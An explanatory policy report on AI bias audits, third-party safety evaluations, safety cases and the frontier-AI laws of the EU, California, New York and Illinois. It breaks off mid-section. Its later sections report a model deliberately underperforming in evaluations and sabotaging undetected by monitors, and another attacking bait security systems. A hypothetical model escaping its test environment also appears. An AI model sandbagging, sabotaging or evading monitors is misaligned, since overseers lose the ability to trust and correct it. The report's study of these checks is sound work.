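# Bias audits, outside safety evaluations and safety cases in AI policy: how much they shape regulation and accountability

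## What are these assessments, and how can they influence policy?

AI assessments are checks that developers, customers, governments and independent organisations make on artificial intelligence systems and the companies that build them. Some measure what a system does, such as whether a hiring tool passes fewer women than men or whether a model can break into a computer network. Others examine a company's conduct, or its reasons for thinking a product safe. In the United States, state and federal legislators, the executive branch and the AI industry are now proposing assessments by outsiders. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights non-profit, surveys these proposals.

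In November 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a simulated company network with strong defences. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) came out on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI released the model. *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026), published by Anews, reports that the researchers took the result as support for rating the model "Critical", a cyber threshold that OpenAI had defined. The result raises the question of whether OpenAI, the British government or companies with similar networks must now act, and how.

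The response was mostly advice. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had tighter safeguards, with extra vetting for wider access. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that OpenAI had already rated the model Critical. AISI therefore confirmed what the company had said about its own product, the NCSC gave recommendations, and these accounts mention no new duties for anyone.

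### From a test result to a decision

Bogen (2025) complained in *Assessing AI* that people in this field often use the terms auditing, impact assessment, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), evaluation and assurance interchangeably. As a result, a legislator who asks for an "audit" may get a test score and no judgement on whether the score is good enough.

An evaluation measures what an AI system does or can do. AISI's test on a simulated network called Zero Energy shows how much the result depends on the set-up. GPT-6.2 Astra started on a machine with network access but no login credentials for the company's domains, and had to recover the password hash of one administrator account. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. It scored 12 out of 12 with OpenAI's safeguards off and no human defenders on the network, and a router error that AISI had missed gave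 it an easier start than the designers intended.

Private firms also run outside safety evaluations. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the success rate on the firm's easy hacking challenges rose from 14% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and on the hard ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top "Elite" class. Failures, like successes, can be hard to interpret. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not finish an AISI exercise on industrial control systems, AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such systems, since it had got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching them.

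A bias evaluation measures whether a system's results or errors differ between groups of people. Suppose a hiring tool passes 60 of every 100 men who apply and 45 of every 100 women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group selected most often, so for women it is 45/60, or 0.75. An evaluator could measure errors instead, such as the share of qualified applicants the tool wrongly rejects, and the two measures can give conflicting results for the same tool. Someone still has to find out what causes a gap and decide how large a gap is tolerable.

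An audit is a check of a system or an organisation against a stated standard, and it ends in a reported conclusion. The EU's Digital Services Act requires one every year from very large online platforms. As Bogen describes the procedure, the platform hands over its internal controls and data, and the auditor must conclude "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The standard is what separates this from a measurement. An impact ratio becomes part of an audit once somebody compares it with a rule, or checks that the employer calculated it properly. (Bogen likewise treats measuring the ratio as a narrower exercise than a bias audit.)

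A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. In 2024, AISI published a template for one common type, in which the developer argues that its model lacks the ability to carry out cyberattacks. After Zero Energy, that argument would be very hard to make for GPT-6.2 Astra, so a safety case for the model would have to rest on OpenAI's safeguards and access controls.

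A risk framework is a published document in which a developer states which risks it tests for, the thresholds it uses, and what it will do when a model reaches one. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and it is the source of the Critical level. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a guide from the leading developers' industry body, a developer usually starts by testing whether a model crosses a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help with a biological or chemical weapon. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release.

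In principle, an evaluation produces evidence, a safety case is an argument from that evidence to a conclusion, an audit checks the evidence, the argument or the company's conduct, and a framework sets out the steps the company should take in response. In the Astra case, the 12 successes are strong evidence of capability, but they are not evidence of whether the public version would help a criminal, because AISI had switched off the safeguards. A safety case for release would need separate tests of the safeguards, and an auditor could then check whether OpenAI had run them and taken the steps its framework prescribes.

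Buck, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood who posts under that name on the forum LessWrong, thinks people lump together two very different jobs, producing facts and analysing evidence. A specialist who tries to break into a developer's servers produces one fact. Whoever judges the overall risk is several steps removed from that work and relies mostly on facts the company reports. Buck doubts that the same organisation needs to do both jobs. The assessments are also less neatly nested in practice than on paper. An audit of procedures, for instance, may involve no test of the model.

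### Who assesses, and with what access

In a first-party assessment, the developer examines its own system. In a second-party assessment, the customer does, as when an employer tests a hiring tool before buying it. A third-party assessment is done by someone who belongs to neither group. In November 2026, companies still did much of the testing of advanced models internally, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. CDT argues that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. It adds that building evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure remains notoriously difficult, and outsiders face that problem too.

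A "third party" may also be less independent than the term suggests. Bogen judges independence by how much control the assessed company has over which systems the assessor examines, which questions the assessor may ask, and whether the findings are made public. The Frontier Model Forum lists three functions for outsiders, which differ a lot in how much control they leave the company. Outsiders may confirm the developer's own work, test the model with methods they choose themselves, or supplement the internal team by designing specialised tests for it. A biologist who designs tests for the internal team is formally a third party but is effectively working as an extra member of the developer's staff.

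*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. There is a sound security reason for this delay, since publishing a working attack before the flaw is fixed would be risky. But it also means that the developer hears of a problem first and the public may learn of it only after it is fixed.

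Assessors can have roughly three levels of access. With query access only, they send inputs and read outputs, much as a customer would, though the developer may remove safeguards first, as OpenAI did for Zero Energy. This is often enough to find out what a model can do. Access to model internals means access to the model's parameters, the computations between input and output, or checkpoints (copies saved during training). It can help when outputs alone are ambiguous, for example when an assessor suspects that a model is concealing its aims. With access to company records and staff, an assessor can read incident logs and interview engineers. Without that, it is hard to see how an outsider could establish whether a company did what it said.

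The deepest arrangement so far is probably the one OpenAI announced in November 2026. Four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, became embedded assessors, meaning outside evaluators with continuing access to a developer's internal systems, records or staff. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may see checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and may talk to the researchers responsible, depending on the evaluation. Apollo, for example, will examine records of flagged behaviour to judge whether models could work covertly against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

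Critics think this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved in advance. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Lack of access to Slack matters little for measuring a model's hacking skill, but those messages may be the best evidence of whether managers took a warning seriously.

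Deep access creates a problem that Buck calls "evidence-laundering", though not as an insult. The assessor sees private facts but publishes only a conclusion, such as "based on private facts, things look ok". This protects the company's secrets, but readers cannot check the reasoning and must trust the assessor instead of the company.

### Four routes into policy

An assessment can simply inform lawmakers. AISI describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, and it had studied more than 30 systems by the time of its first trends report in December 2025. DSIT's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presented that report as data for decision makers and explicitly not as policy recommendations. TRT Haber reported that the Zero Energy findings reached the Prime Minister before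 he declared that the time had come to draw a clear line to keep humans in control of AI. It is unclear whether the findings changed what he said. This kind of influence is the hardest to trace, because ministers who read test results have usually read many other things too.

A legislature can also make an assessment a condition of release or sale. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements, before they can sell it. The force of this assessment depends on what the requirements contain, and Bogen notes that the Act's checks on accuracy and robustness focus largely on process.

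In a third route, an assessor checks whether a company has kept a promise. OpenAI tied its embedded assessors to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which, in the company's words, "we agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls". A promise gives the assessor a standard to check against even where no statute exists. But the company wrote the promise, or at least agreed to its wording, so it will have had some say in how easy it is to keep.

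An assessment can also serve as evidence in enforcement and lawsuits. Bogen's example is a requirement that companies measure disparities in a system's outcomes, which somebody could later challenge under civil rights law. California's bill SB 1047 of 2024 would have let the state's attorney general demand developers' audit reports and sue over violations. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited 80 incidents that in his view showed a "loss of control". In a case like that, both sides would probably want records of what the company had tested, what it found and when. A company that expects its results to be used in court has a reason to test carefully, but also a reason not to look for problems.

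Assessment is one of several policy tools. Liability makes whoever is legally responsible for harm pay for it afterwards. Government approval requirements bar developers from releasing a product until a public authority agrees. Incident reporting requires companies to tell an authority when something goes wrong. Disclosure requires them to publish information and leaves readers to judge it.

### Three tests of influence

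The claim that an assessment "shapes policy" is hard to disprove unless it is made more specific. Three questions help. Does the law require the assessment? Does anyone behave differently after it? Does anyone have to answer for the result, by paying a penalty, withdrawing a product or losing a case?

Zero Energy is not an especially strong example of influence. AISI has described its security work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary collaboration. It is unclear whether AISI's testing changed OpenAI's behaviour. OpenAI released the model with tighter safeguards, but it had also rated the model Critical under its own rules, so it might have done the same without AISI. The pre-release tests ran from 10 to 13 November, days before the launch, and what AISI told the company in private may have mattered. Outsiders mostly have to rely on what companies choose to say, so the Belfer Center's *Do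 Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* analyses publicly available evidence on company responses. The accounts of the test give no sign that anyone had to answer for the result.

The reverse can also easily happen, where the law requires an assessment but nothing else follows. A legislature can oblige a company to carry out an assessment without obliging it to do well on it. Bogen sees this weakness in the Digital Services Act. Auditors who find fault must suggest improvements and a timetable, but Bogen thinks it will probably remain difficult to get the right response without concrete expectations of how a platform should deal with a particular risk. The company may also control the scope and so keep the assessor from asking awkward questions, or the findings may go to someone who has no power to fix the problem.

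Accountability also requires an authority or injured person to learn of the result, identify a rule that it breaks, and have the legal power and money to pursue it. In the hiring tool example, if a law requires only that the employer calculate and publish the tool's impact ratio every year, an employer that publishes 0.75 has complied in full and can publish the same ratio the next year.

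## Which laws require assessments, and what happens after a bad result?

In December 2026, the European Union and California both have laws in force that oblige developers of the most capable AI models to assess the risks. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the main duties in Illinois start a year after that. The consequences of a bad result differ a lot. In the EU a regulator can make a company withdraw its model, while the American laws mostly lead to a published document and perhaps a fine. (Rules on bias, such as New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring tools and Colorado's rules on automated decisions, are a separate body of law and mostly concern other companies.)

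### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has one set of assessment rules for high-risk systems and another for the largest general-purpose models.

A system counts as high-risk if it is used for a purpose listed in the Act, such as sorting job applications or scoring people's credit, or if it is a safety component in certain products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts. For most systems on the list, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, with no outside review required, under a procedure called internal control. The provider compares its quality management, technical documents and design process with the Act's requirements, signs a declaration that the system conforms, and adds the CE mark. The main exception is biometric systems, such as face recognition, for which the provider needs an outside certifier unless it has fully applied the official technical standards.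 AI in regulated products goes through the existing procedure for that product, which often involves an outside certifier.

The Act requires providers to examine their data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, but it sets no minimum impact ratio or other score that a hiring tool must reach. A provider that finds a problem must fix it before lawfully selling the system, though under internal control the provider may be the only one who knows about it. Once the system is on sale, national authorities can order the provider to correct or withdraw it. The fine for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

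The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, including by red-teaming, to assess and reduce the systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model against theft.

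The requirement to use outside evaluators comes from the Code of Practice, not Article 55. The Code is a voluntary document that developers can sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to test a model themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test it too. They can skip the independent evaluation if the model is similar to another already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The first exception seems reasonable, since retesting near-copies would waste scarce expertise. The second weakens the duty when evaluators are hard to find, which could well be the case for the newest and least understood risks.

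On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, require access to a model, including its source code, and evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

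Vietnam, like the EU, has binding rules. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), its AI law requires conformity assessments, audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and again after significant changes.

### California and New York: publish a framework and report incidents

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must write, implement and publish a risk framework, publish a transparency report when they release a model, and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk. According to the Governor of California (2025), the law also lets companies and the public report critical safety incidents to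 the state's Office of Emergency Services, protects whistleblowers, and creates a civil penalty that the attorney general can enforce. The maximum penalty is $1 million.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to implementing SB 53, explains the reasoning behind the law. AI changes so quickly that lawmakers who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to address this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. It relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and it empowers government bodies to verify their claims.

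So far, California relies much more on trust than on verification. SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside a company to check whether the company follows its framework, so the state has to rely on the documents it receives, whistleblowers and whatever its own staff can find out. Ziosi also argues that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

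New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is now very similar to California's SB 53 and the Illinois law, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats all three as versions of one template. They differ mostly in details. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, notes that New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) adds that New York, unlike California, allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, but it lacks California's whistleblower protections.

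If a developer in either state tests a new model and finds that it gives real help with building a biological weapon, the developer must do whatever its own framework prescribes and disclose a summary of the assessment. Neither state has a licensing authority that could block the model's release. DLA Piper describes all three state laws as focused on transparency and reporting "rather than substantive restrictions on model development and deployment".

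### Illinois: an outside audit every year

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds the outside check that the other two states lack. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. It uses California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, and counts the revenue of affiliated companies too.

Law firms describe the law's start dates differently. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must pay a fee and file a disclosure statement naming its owners and contact people before it develops or deploys a frontier model in the state. The duties to have and follow a framework and to hire an auditor every year begin on 1 January 2028. A company that crosses the thresholds later gets 90 days to hire an auditor. The first audit reports will therefore probably not appear until well into 2028.

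The framework has to cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it then applies, the security of unreleased models, and risks from the company's internal use, such as a model that gets around the systems meant to oversee it. A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. This definition doesn't cover a model that treats job applicants unfairly, no matter how many it affects.

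The statute requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" using third parties to assess risks and safeguards. This is weaker than Cooley's summary, which lists the use of third-party evaluators among the things a framework must include. A developer could arguably comply with a paragraph about the rare occasions when it uses them. The annual auditor is mandatory, but checks compliance rather than testing the model.

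The statute also makes the audit narrower than some summaries suggest. The auditor checks compliance with "this Section", which covers frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements about risk, while Cooley and Levi and colleagues describe an audit of compliance with the whole Act. The deadlines for reporting incidents and the protections for whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor would still look at some incident handling, because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

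The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including the unredacted versions of everything the company publishes. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment must not depend on the result.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and, if not, describe and explain each material deviation and recommend better ways of ensuring compliance. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge of the framework have real authority. The report must list who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kind of information they saw, and the lead auditor must sign it. The assessment of internal controls may be the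 most useful part because it covers how the company makes decisions, which outsiders can't learn from a model's test scores.

If the report is bad, the developer must still publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer does the redacting itself. It may remove what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it has to describe and justify each removal as far as those concerns allow.

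DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. This is a weakness, but perhaps a limited one. The developer must keep the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward, so the attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit. The Act also exempts unredacted reports "in the possession of" the state from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that the drafters expected officials to obtain some of them.

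The Act does not require the developer to adopt the auditor's recommendations. The attorney general can sue if the developer breaks its own framework, publishes a false statement about its compliance, skips the audit, or fails to publish a required document or report a critical incident. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can bring such a case, because the Act gives private citizens no right to sue.

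Only large frontier developers face these penalties. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of them, which earn just over $500 million a year, and much less for the leading developers. A company seems unlikely to change an important release to avoid a fine of that size. It may worry more about bad publicity or the use of the report in another lawsuit. Cooley warns clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in litigation, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege (the right to keep communications with lawyers confidential) in the audit. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the law requires one, so that the company can find and fix problems early. If developers take this advice, the Act will have some effect before any auditor writes an official report.

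The state can also learn of problems that never appear in an audit. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Employees who work on critical safety risks can report directly to the attorney general if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the Act or is creating a specific and substantial danger. The public will see little of this, because the internal-use assessments, incident reports and employ-ee reports are all exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

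### California's auditor laws, and Virginia's study

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about who may carry out AI audits. Neither law requires developers to have an audit.

From 1 January 2029, California's AB 1405 will bar anyone from selling or conducting a "covered" AI audit in the state without registering with its Government Operations Agency, according to Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, and they must keep their reports for at least ten years. Each report must cover what the auditor examined, the audit's limitations, whether the company followed its internal safety standards, and how it should fix any deficiencies. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose registration, and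 the agency can refer the case to the attorney general, but the law sets no consequences for a developer whose audit goes badly.

SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier. The agency will designate some auditors as independent verification organisations, after considering their expertise, staff and independence from the companies they assess. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the law does not "require any person, partnership, or corporation" that develops or operates AI to hire one. Each organisation must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but it doesn't have to report what it found at any developer.

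A developer might still want an audit because it could help in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the developer's audit to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that an earlier draft gave certified developers a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning a court would have assumed the developer had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise. The legislature dropped that provision. Under the final text, a good audit helps the developer, though it is unclear how much, and an injured person could presumably try to use a bad one against it.

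Nine days after signing the two laws, Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) to speed them up. The order refers to apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products and to AI agents defeating security protocols. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the agency must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 requires, and complete key work on the auditor register by 1 December 2027. Both dates fall after Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so his successor will decide how hard to press the agency to meet them.

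The order also told state officials to work with outside experts and recommend, by 16 November 2026, whether California should go further. They had to consider placing verification organisations inside developers' labs, requiring outside verification of frameworks and risk assessments, and requiring a "kill switch" that could shut down a frontier model. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that in 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which included a similar shutdown requirement. The order doesn't impose any of these measures on developers. The recommendations are for changes to state law, which the legislature would have to pass.

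The list also included a wider definition of the incidents that companies must report. Under the Illinois statute, which closely follows California's definitions, loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model escaped its test environment and broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone, the developer might not have to report it, unless the damage was catastrophic or the model had also deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. This is a large gap, because a regulator would most want to hear about this kind of near miss.

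Virginia has so far only ordered a study. According to DLA Piper, the state's SB 384 directs state officials to evaluate whether a system of independent verification organisations would be feasible and what effect it would have.

### Voluntary arrangements in Washington and London

The US federal government has no equivalent of these state laws. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 covers government access to developers' models, but that access is voluntary.

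The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is voluntary too. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported it that month as an agreement to "self-police", and its terms include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. No court can enforce it. A signatory that an auditor finds has fallen short may face embarrassment or political pressure, but it has broken no law. The Accord is also unlikely to exempt developers from the Illinois audit. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own rules, but only if the federal rules require independent audits at least as strict. A developer that chooses this route and then breaks the federal rules also violates the Illinois Act.

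Congress may change this. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license the organisations that audit large frontier developers. In November, the Democrat Lori Trahan was reworking a separate bill she had co-written, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would widen the duty to report safety incidents and add disclosure and audit rules on recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop further models largely without people. It would override only less strict state AI laws, so the stricter parts of the Illinois Act would presumably survive. Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him.

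The midterm elections made a stricter bill more plausible. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats to 173 in the new House, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Those majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, and Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January will also have to be reintroduced.

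The United Kingdom relies on voluntary testing by AISI. Its tests are probably more demanding than any an Illinois auditor will run, but developers can decline them, and AISI cannot block a release even if a model shows alarming skill at hacking.

The table sets out the position in December 2026.

| Regime | Who is covered | What is assessed | By whom | From when | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
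| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of systems for listed uses or in certain regulated products | Conformity with the Act's requirements | Mostly the provider; outside certifiers for some biometric systems and products | 2 December 2027 (listed uses); 2 August 2028 (products) | No lawful sale until fixed; later correction, withdrawal or fines |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models presumed risky above 10²⁵ operations | Systemic risks and safeguards | The developer; also outsiders under the Code of Practice, with exceptions | Duties August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 | Commission can require changes, restriction or withdrawal, and fine up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
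| California SB 53 | Mainly developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Catastrophic risk, under the company's own framework | The developer | 1 January 2026 | Company follows its framework; penalty up to $1 million for violations |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar to California | The developer | 1 January 2027 | As in California, but up to $3 million for repeat violations |
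| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Catastrophic risk; compliance with the framework section | The developer; an independent auditor for compliance | Framework and audit 1 January 2028 | Redacted report published; attorney general may seek up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | Auditors | Auditors' independence, methods and competence | Government Operations Agency | Designation criteria due 1 May 2027; registration mandatory 1 January 2029 | Auditor may lose registration or designation; no penalty for the developer |
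| White House Accord | Six signatory companies | Internal safety controls | External auditor | Signed 29 September 2026 | No legal penalty |
| UK | Developers that agree to take part | Model capabilities and safeguards | AISI | Already under way | Advice to the developer and government; no power to block release |

### Following a framework does not make a model safe

The three American state laws let each developer write its own framework, and in Illinois an auditor will check whether the developer has followed it. A law can instead set a standard that the product has to meet. The shutdown requirement in SB 1047 was a clear standard of this kind, because it depended on whether a developer could switch off its model. The EU's duty to reduce systemic risk is much vaguer, but it still concerns the risk itself, and the Commission can disagree with a developer about whether the developer has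 done enough.

Suppose a developer in Illinois in 2028 has a framework that calls for extra safeguards against cyberattacks once a model solves 30 of the company's 40 hacking challenges. A new model solves 24, so the company releases it with its ordinary safeguards. The auditor confirms that staff ran the test, that senior managers reviewed the result before the release, and that the company published a summary, and concludes that the developer has substantially complied. But the challenges are short puzzles, and they poorly predict how well a model can carry out long attacks. Given a day and a few hundred dollars' worth of computing, the model can break into a well-defended company network, much as GPT-6.2 Astra did in AISI's test.

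In this example, the company chose the wrong test and the wrong threshold, but nobody lied or skipped a step. The auditor's task did not include choosing a better test or threshold. An auditor who noticed the problem could mention it, but the recommendations the Act requires are about how to ensure compliance. The company could raise the threshold to 35 before its next release, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

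The Act provides a partial remedy by prohibiting developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer told the public that the risk was low after its own engineers had shown that the model could carry out such attacks, the attorney general could sue. But the Act exempts statements that are made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, which would probably protect a developer that hadn't checked whether its model could carry out the attacks.

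Lawmakers have a reason to leave the thresholds to the companies, because it is hard to say how many solved challenges make a model dangerous, and a number in a 2026 statute might be useless by 2028. Ziosi's argument about acting too early is strong here. But a state could leave the number out of the statute and still limit the developer's choice, for example by letting a public body reject a threshold that is plainly too high. None of the three state laws does this. The laws also give a cautious legal department a reason to keep the framework vague, because in Illinois breaking a precise promise can cost the company $1 million, and a vague promise is much harder to break.

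## Do companies' risk frameworks bind them?

State laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to follow their own risk frameworks, so how much these laws constrain developers depends heavily on what the developers have written. A framework can lead a company to delay a model or limit who may use it, and OpenAI's framework had some of these effects on GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026. But the company decides when a model has crossed a threshold, judges its own safeguards and can rewrite the framework, so it is mostly bound only as long as it chooses to be.

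### From a named risk to a release: GPT-6 Astra

A developer starts by naming the risks it will track. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, meaning models that speed up AI research. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

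The developer then sets capability thresholds. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A High model makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model opens up a new kind of route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards even during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

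OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the test material had leaked into the model's training data, so it built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke into both. These examples fall short of "many" critical systems, so OpenAI was probably extrapolating. The framework allows such judgement, and OpenAI used it to choose the stricter rating.

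The fourth step is to apply the safeguards tied to the threshold. OpenAI wanted protection against two dangers, malicious users and a model that launches attacks on its own initiative. It trained Astra to refuse malicious users more firmly. In tests where an attacker tries to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's other filters would have to catch the rest, about one request in twelve. To test for unauthorised attacks, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems vulnerable as bait. Sol attacked them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in a clarification added six days after release, cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

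OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions, but its *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When researchers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage that the monitors missed.

Finally, the company decides on release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation. Senior management approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Access for defensive security work was to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

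*Path to Astra* reports test results but no pass mark fixed in advance, so an outsider can't tell whether 91.5% was comfortably or barely enough. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made much the same complaint about the 2025 version of the framework (PF). It found that version better organised than the old one, but said its sections on safeguards generally gave no required level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

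### Did the framework hold OpenAI back?

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

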